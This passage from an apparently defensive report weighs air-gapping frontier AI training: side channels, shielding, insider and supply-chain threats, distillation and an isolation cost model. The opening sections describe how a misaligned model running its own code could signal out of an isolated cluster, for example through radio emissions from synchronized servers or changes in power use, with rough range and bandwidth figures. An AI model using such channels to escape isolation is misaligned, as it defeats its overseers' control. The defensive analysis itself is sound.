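Banning phones and watches would remove the receivers that several of these attacks need, but radio signals could still reach a receiver outside the room or one that an insider had hidden nearby. Sandboxing the code would not reliably prevent it from transmitting. RAMBO still had an error rate below 1 percent when Guri ran it inside a virtual machine, and BitJabber needs only an ordinary user's privileges. A misaligned model that could run its own code might therefore be able to transmit, but it would need someone outside to receive the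 message.

### In a hall with thousands of servers

Most of the differences between a large data center and the laboratories make attacks harder. Servers generally have no screens or speakers, so PIXHELL, SmartAttack and TEMPEST-LoRa mainly threaten the office computers where researchers work. Cooling fans would drown out faint sounds, and the heat from neighboring machines would hide small changes in temperature.

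Radio signals would also face a lot of interference. Servers of the same model run their memory at the same speed, so thousands of them would emit at similar frequencies. Guri warns that other heavy work on the same computer can interrupt the signal. He considers deliberate random memory activity as a defense, but objects that it slows the machine down. A training run would create much of the same interference through its normal work.

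The hall might still contain strong transmitters. Zhan and colleagues say that servers emit as strongly as desktops, and the one server tested in *ODINI* had a theoretical capacity similar to the desktops'. None of the experiments used AI accelerators, which keep most of the weights in stacked memory next to the processor. That memory may emit much less or at different frequencies.

Infecting many machines could make a channel faster. Guri received sound from four screens at once on different frequencies and says that each additional screen adds bandwidth. If a thousand servers could each send a separate stream at 1,000 bits per second, they could send a terabyte in 93 days. In practice, it would be very hard to separate a thousand signals from nearly identical machines.

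Sending the same message from every machine would be easier and increase the range. A thousand servers transmitting together would produce a thousand times the power, which in open space extends the range about 32 times. RAMBO's 7 meters would become about 220 meters, before accounting for walls and interference. The machines would have to transmit in sync, but a training cluster already coordinates its machines closely.

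A large cluster could also signal through its electricity use. If malware changed the power use of a 1-gigawatt site by 1 percent, or 10 megawatts, someone could probably measure the change on the power line outside the fence. At one bit per second, sending an encryption key would take about four minutes, and sending 10 kilobytes of notes would take about 22 hours. Batteries could smooth out fast changes in power use, but hiding slower changes would take more storage.

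### Shielding, distance and cost

TEMPEST is the name that the US government and NATO use for protection against spying on a computer's emissions. An organization can buy equipment that emits less, enclose its equipment in metal, or keep outsiders farther away.

A site needs more protection the closer a spy could get. NATO's SDIP-27 standard has three levels, roughly for a spy in the next room, 20 meters away, or 100 meters away. Inspectors assign zones based on how much the building and its surroundings weaken a signal, and the organization then chooses equipment to match. Guri also describes red-black separation, which keeps computers that handle secrets away from radio receivers and from equipment connected to the outside.

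A gigawatt campus could rely partly on distance for protection, since its outer fence may be hundreds of meters from the servers. At that distance, none of the receivers in the first table could pick up a single computer's emissions. Distance would not protect against a receiver inside the fence, and emissions from a thousand synchronized servers might still reach beyond it.

Metal shielding weakens the signal at its source. In open space, every 20 decibels of shielding cuts the range by a factor of 10. Sun and colleagues measured a range of 132 meters, which a 60-decibel shield would reduce to about 13 centimeters and the 100 decibels in the SL5 draft's rack specification would reduce to about 1 millimeter. This rule isn't accurate at such short distances, but it shows how large the safety margin is.

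A capable attacker could use up much of that margin. A thousand synchronized machines would add 30 decibels, and a bigger antenna and slower transmission might add another 30. The range would then be back to 132 meters with a 60-decibel shield and about 1.3 meters with a 100-decibel shield.

Even the full specification doesn't cover frequencies below 1 kilohertz, and the magnetic signals in *ODINI* were well below that. Distance is a better defense against these signals because they fade within a couple of meters.

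Published cost figures for shielding a large AI data center are hard to find. Guri calls metal enclosures too costly for wide use, and Sun and colleagues say only a few highly secret sites, such as military sites, can afford large shielded areas. Neither gives a price. But an AI company has a much larger budget than most organizations. At 130 kilowatts per rack, 1 gigawatt could power about 7,700 racks. If a shielded enclosure for each rack cost an extra $100,000 (an assumed figure), the total would be $770 million, a small share of the tens of billions of dollars that a 1-gigawatt site costs. Shielding only the racks that process protected models would cost less.

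Operating shielded racks every day may be a bigger problem than buying them. Each rack needs electricity, cooling and thousands of data connections, and every opening for a cable or pipe can leak radio waves unless engineers filter or shape it properly. Technicians also have to open the doors to replace failed parts, and an open door breaks the shield. With thousands of racks, some doors would probably be open at any time. Shielding the whole hall instead would avoid this, but a receiver inside the hall could then pick up the racks' signals.

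Thiergart and colleagues have left open both the strength of the rack shielding and which TEMPEST zone secure areas should belong to. They don't give a reason for leaving the zone open, but the answer depends partly on what a company wants to protect. Their draft says that the choice of physical security rules depends on whether the company is worried only about the theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, models acting on their own and the theft of training methods. The slow channels would hardly matter if weights were the only concern, but a company that also wants to protect keys and methods has to stop signals of a few bits per second.

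The answer also depends on the site and the hardware, and the published experiments provide little information about either. Before ordering thousands of enclosures, a company should build one rack, run test signals on its chips and measure them at the wall and the fence.

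## Which threats remain, and whether isolation is worth its cost

An air gap blocks attacks that come over a network, but a company can still lose a training method when the researcher who invented it takes another job. The value of an air gap therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from network attacks. Its main drawback is probably slower research. Nobody has good figures for either, but it is possible to calculate how much safer isolation would have to make a company to justify a given delay.

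| Threat | Effect of an air gap around training | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote theft of weights | Stops it, if nobody has added a hidden connection | Searches for unrecorded links, and separate protection for released models |
| Insiders | Slows them | Vetting, two-person rules and limits on what each person can see |
| Tampered hardware | Cuts off remote control but doesn't prevent sabotage | Inspection and several suppliers |
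| Methods in people's heads | Leaves the threat untouched | Fewer people who know each secret |
| Distillation through public access | Leaves the threat untouched once the model is on sale | Monitoring of customer accounts |
| Physical attack | Leaves the threat untouched | Guards, tamper-resistant chips and backups |

### Insiders, altered chips and break-ins

An air gap prevents insiders from stealing files the easiest way, by uploading them to a personal account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 US indictment of a Chinese national who worked for a large American technology company. Prosecutors accused the employee of uploading proprietary technical information and leaving to start a company. On an isolated network, the same person would have had to carry a drive out or photograph a screen, which is slower and riskier but still possible for a determined employee.

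Companies can limit the damage a spy on staff could do by dividing their secrets into compartments, so that the spy sees only one part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have the operating system enforce these divisions, even against administrators, at the fourth of their five security levels. They also suggest mandatory vacations, because suspicious activity can come to light while the person responsible is away.

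Compartmentalization makes research harder because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams. Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Internal AI tools would have to follow the same access rules as their users, because a coding assistant with access to all the company's code could suggest a secret technique to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

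Chips have to come from outside, so an air gap can't keep out a chip altered at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor installed during manufacturing could bypass every other security mechanism. Isolation would stop the attacker from sending the chip commands over the internet, but the chip could still corrupt calculations on its own.

The SL5 draft calls for testing a sample of accelerators before accepting them and for inspecting critical parts, for example with X-rays. Sampling works best against widespread tampering. If 1 percent of the chips had a backdoor that the test could recognize, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If a state had altered only 10 chips in a shipment of 100,000, the same sample would include one 3 percent of the time. Ten might be enough for sabotage, because the chips pool their results at every step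 and an error in one can affect the whole model.

RAND's list of threats also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. Isolation may make a site a more attractive target by concentrating weights and staff there. Chips that erase their data when someone tampers with them would limit what intruders could take, but would not help if the attacker wanted to destroy the site or cut its power. To recover from such an attack, the company needs a backup of its weights somewhere else. The backup gives thieves a second target, so the company should encrypt it and keep the key at a different location.

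### Know-how that leaves with people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts which attacks on training methods would be feasible for each class of attacker. The resulting list has 44 types of attack. Workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people). They thought even amateurs could get secrets from former employees.

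Another low-tech method is elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation toward something secret. A researcher at a conference dinner may not realize which remark revealed a method. Spies can also listen in on meetings. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device hidden inside, and the Americans did not find the device until 1952. A similar device in a meeting room could record a discussion of a company's latest methods, however well the company had isolated its computers.

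These ratings are informed opinions rather than measurements. Only one of the 20 experts specialized in AI research, so the group may have misjudged how easily a rival could use what it learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen method is of little direct use without enough chips, data and skilled engineers. Some methods also lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently, so a company could save its strictest rules for methods that are likely to stay secret and useful for years.

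The fourth security level includes air-gapped networks for this work. The fifth adds complete isolation, a ban on remote work with the protected methods, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Most of these additions restrict people rather than computers, so they could reduce leaks that an air gap can't. They would also make it much harder to hire researchers.

The experts disagreed sharply about whether such measures were worthwhile, but both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive.

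### Distillation through public access

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything, by asking it questions and training another model on the answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

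The companies allegedly used ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers, and proxy services known as "transfer stations" that get around geographic restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. All of this traffic goes through the connections that serve paying customers. A bandwidth cap would not stop it, since 10 billion tokens take up only about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.

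The three agencies recommend looking for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The last measure could harm legitimate customers flagged by mistake, who would get worse answers without knowing why.

Distillation is a reason to delay a model's release, but it also weakens the case for isolation. The agencies say it significantly shortened the Chinese companies' development timelines. If rivals can close part of the gap this way, they gain less from stealing the weights of a released model. The case for an air gap is therefore strongest for unreleased models and the methods behind them.

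### A simple cost model

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest foreign rival, and isolation slows its research by 10 percent, which shortens its lead by 1.2 months over a year. Suppose also that a theft would erase the whole lead. If isolation cuts the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points, for example from 30 percent to 10 percent, it saves an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months of lead, exactly as much as the slower research loses.

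More generally, for a lead of *L* months and a slowdown of *s*, the yearly chance of theft has to fall by at least 12*s* / *L*. That threshold counts only the lost lead. A thief could also remove the model's safety training and use the model for cyberattacks, or study it to plan sabotage. If avoiding those harms is worth another *H* months of lead, the required reduction is 12*s* / (*L* + *H*). The last column of the table assumes that *H* is six months.

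| Lead | Slowdown | Lead lost per year | Required reduction, counting only the lead | Required reduction, counting other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 1.2 months | 20 points | 10 points |
| 3 months | 10% | 1.2 months | 40 points | 13 points |
| 6 months | 25% | 3 months | 50 points | 25 points |
| 3 months | 25% | 3 months | 100 points | 33 points |

With a three-month lead and a 25 percent slowdown, isolation would at best save as much of the lead as it lost, and only if theft were otherwise certain and the air gap always prevented it.

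The other harms matter most when the lead is short, and they fall largely on people outside the company. Nevo argues that this is one reason companies invest too little in security. A company with a three-month lead and a 10 percent slowdown might reject isolation because it doesn't expect the 40-point reduction it would need, while a government that counted all the harms would need only 13 points.

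Several of the model's assumptions favor isolation. It leaves out the cost of buildings and guards, and it counts any theft as erasing the whole lead. A thief who got the weights but not the training methods might fall behind again when the company released its next model. If a theft erased only half of a six-month lead, the required reduction would double to 40 points.

The model also assumes that the company's competitors don't isolate their own research. If the US government required every American developer to isolate its research, none would lose much ground to the others, though all would still lose time to foreign rivals.

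The slowdown also adds up. Isolation would use up a six-month lead in five years at 1.2 months per year, or in two years at 3 months per year. A company that can't sustain isolation indefinitely should save it for the period when a theft would do the most harm.

The real slowdown could be well above or below 10 percent. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 totaled 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year, but they affected only part of its work. Forlini reported that smaller training runs and product development continued during the first pause. However, the 25 days don't include the continuing delays from stricter controls, which OpenAI said were also costly. Neither the pauses nor these delays measure the effect of a full air gap.

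There is even less evidence about the chance of theft. Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert thought that something close to a government project could reduce the risk of theft from probable to single digits, which implies a drop of more than 40 percentage points. That would be enough in two of the table's four rows, even without counting other harms. But this is one person's guess about a whole security program, not just an air gap, and the period it covers is unclear.

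### What cheaper measures would leave for an air gap to do

A company should compare isolation with the best of the less disruptive options, as well as with its current security. In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of theft is 40 percent without new measures. Less disruptive measures cut it to 20 percent and slow research by 2 percent, while full isolation cuts it to 5 percent and slows research by 10 percent.

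With a six-month lead, the cheaper measures save 1.2 months on average and lose about a quarter of a month. Moving from these to full isolation saves another 0.9 months but loses another 0.96, so it isn't quite worthwhile. If harms beyond the lost lead are valued at six months, the extra step saves 1.8 months, well above the 0.96 it loses. The case for full isolation therefore depends heavily on those harms.

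Keeping fewer copies of the weights may improve security the most for the least disruption. RAND's second security level already requires companies to keep weights on servers and off laptops. Using fewer servers and sites also helps. If each data center had an independent 3 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 26 percent with ten data centers and about 6 percent with two. Going from ten to two would slow research very little, though the company might have less capacity to serve customers. The benefit would be smaller if all the sites used the same software, since one flaw could expose them all.

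Bandwidth caps are another cheap way to protect the weights of a model with few users, though not the training methods behind it.

Confidential computing would help more with released models. It keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so someone who controls the server can't read the weights. This is especially useful in rented data centers, which an air gap around training does not protect. Today's commercial chips leave gaps in this protection, but Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not depend on the server's main processor being trustworthy. Nevo wants the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund work on confidential computing for AI.

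A company could also isolate only its most dangerous models, whereas the SL5 standard air-gaps the whole development network and isolates those models further inside it. If this slowed a fifth of the company's research by 25 percent and didn't affect the rest, the overall slowdown would be 5 percent. With a six-month lead, isolation would then need to reduce the chance of theft by only 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. But if everyone else had to wait for results from the isolated models, the overall slowdown could approach 25 percent.

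Preparing now and isolating later takes money and engineering time, but it doesn't slow most research until the company turns the restrictions on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need strong protection within several years to start early on buildings, staff screening and supplier checks. Some of that money would be wasted if the company never isolated its work.

### The best case for each approach

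The strongest argument for full isolation soon is that a company can relax rules that turn out to be too strict, but it can't take back stolen weights. Waiting is also risky because, as the Institute for Security and Technology warns, AI will probably start automating its own research before SL5 is ready.

Thiergart argued that if China caught up with the US, each country would have a much stronger incentive to sabotage the other's AI systems, and other capable states might also attack. The cost model leaves this out because it considers only the lead a company could lose through theft, but a company with no lead could still lose months of work to sabotage.

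Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both allow full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. A company that isolated its training now would accept much of the slowdown but still lack the secure chips and vetted staff that SL5 calls for.

Supporters of optional isolation by 2028 or 2029 can reply that their plan keeps research fast until the protection is most valuable. The secure data center prototyping that MATS describes is meant to make this possible. However, the plan relies on somebody recognizing the right moment and acting on it. If the yearly chance of theft were 40 percent, the chance during a six-month switch to isolation would be about 23 percent. An air gap also can't undo an earlier theft or remove a spy already on the staff. A company that chooses this option should decide in advance which model capabilities or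 warning signs would trigger isolation, because commercial pressure to delay will be strong when the time comes.

Companies can adopt partial isolation now. Dataconomy, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI keeps proprietary technology on offline computers, blocks internet access by default and requires fingerprint scans to enter some areas. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. Most employees can keep working normally under rules like these.

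The company has to know which secrets need protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no clear link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend, so some of the most valuable ideas may also be the easiest to leak.

The most pessimistic view is that no private company can protect its models from a determined state. A company has far fewer resources than a state and no intelligence service to warn it who is planning an attack. Thiergart agrees that SL5 will require cooperation with the government. The former security professional who expected no company to adopt the SL5 measures also doubted that they would work. They thought no set of measures could give even an 80 percent chance of protecting a model for two years against a state's highest-priority effort to steal it. If so, companies and governments should also prepare for the consequences of a theft and decide whether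 some models are too dangerous to build.

Isolation could still be worthwhile even if that is right. In the first row of the table, it needs to reduce the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points. A cut from 60 percent to 40 would be enough, even though the defense would still often fail. Isolation would also stop many weaker attackers. Nevo has proposed testing such defenses by having the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using the methods a foreign state would use. The results would be much better evidence than the current guesses.

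### Whether secrecy weakens outside scrutiny

Strict security could also give AI companies an excuse to tell the public less. The fourth level in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework includes company reviews of publications and rules for employees' social media. A company could use the same rules to suppress embarrassing safety test results. Outside researchers would struggle to check its claims about a model they couldn't access, and employees would find it harder to show anyone evidence of a problem.

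The usual reply is that a company can keep its training methods secret and still be open about risk. It can publish what its models can do, how they performed in safety tests and what went wrong, without explaining how to build them. Outside evaluators could pass the same vetting as employees and work inside the isolated network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include whistleblower reporting and protection at their second level, well before the measures that restrict daily life.

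This shows that security and openness are compatible, but a company that decides for itself what is safe to publish still has an incentive to withhold bad news. The reply is more convincing if the company commits to specific disclosures before isolating its work and gives an outside body enough access to check that those disclosures are complete.
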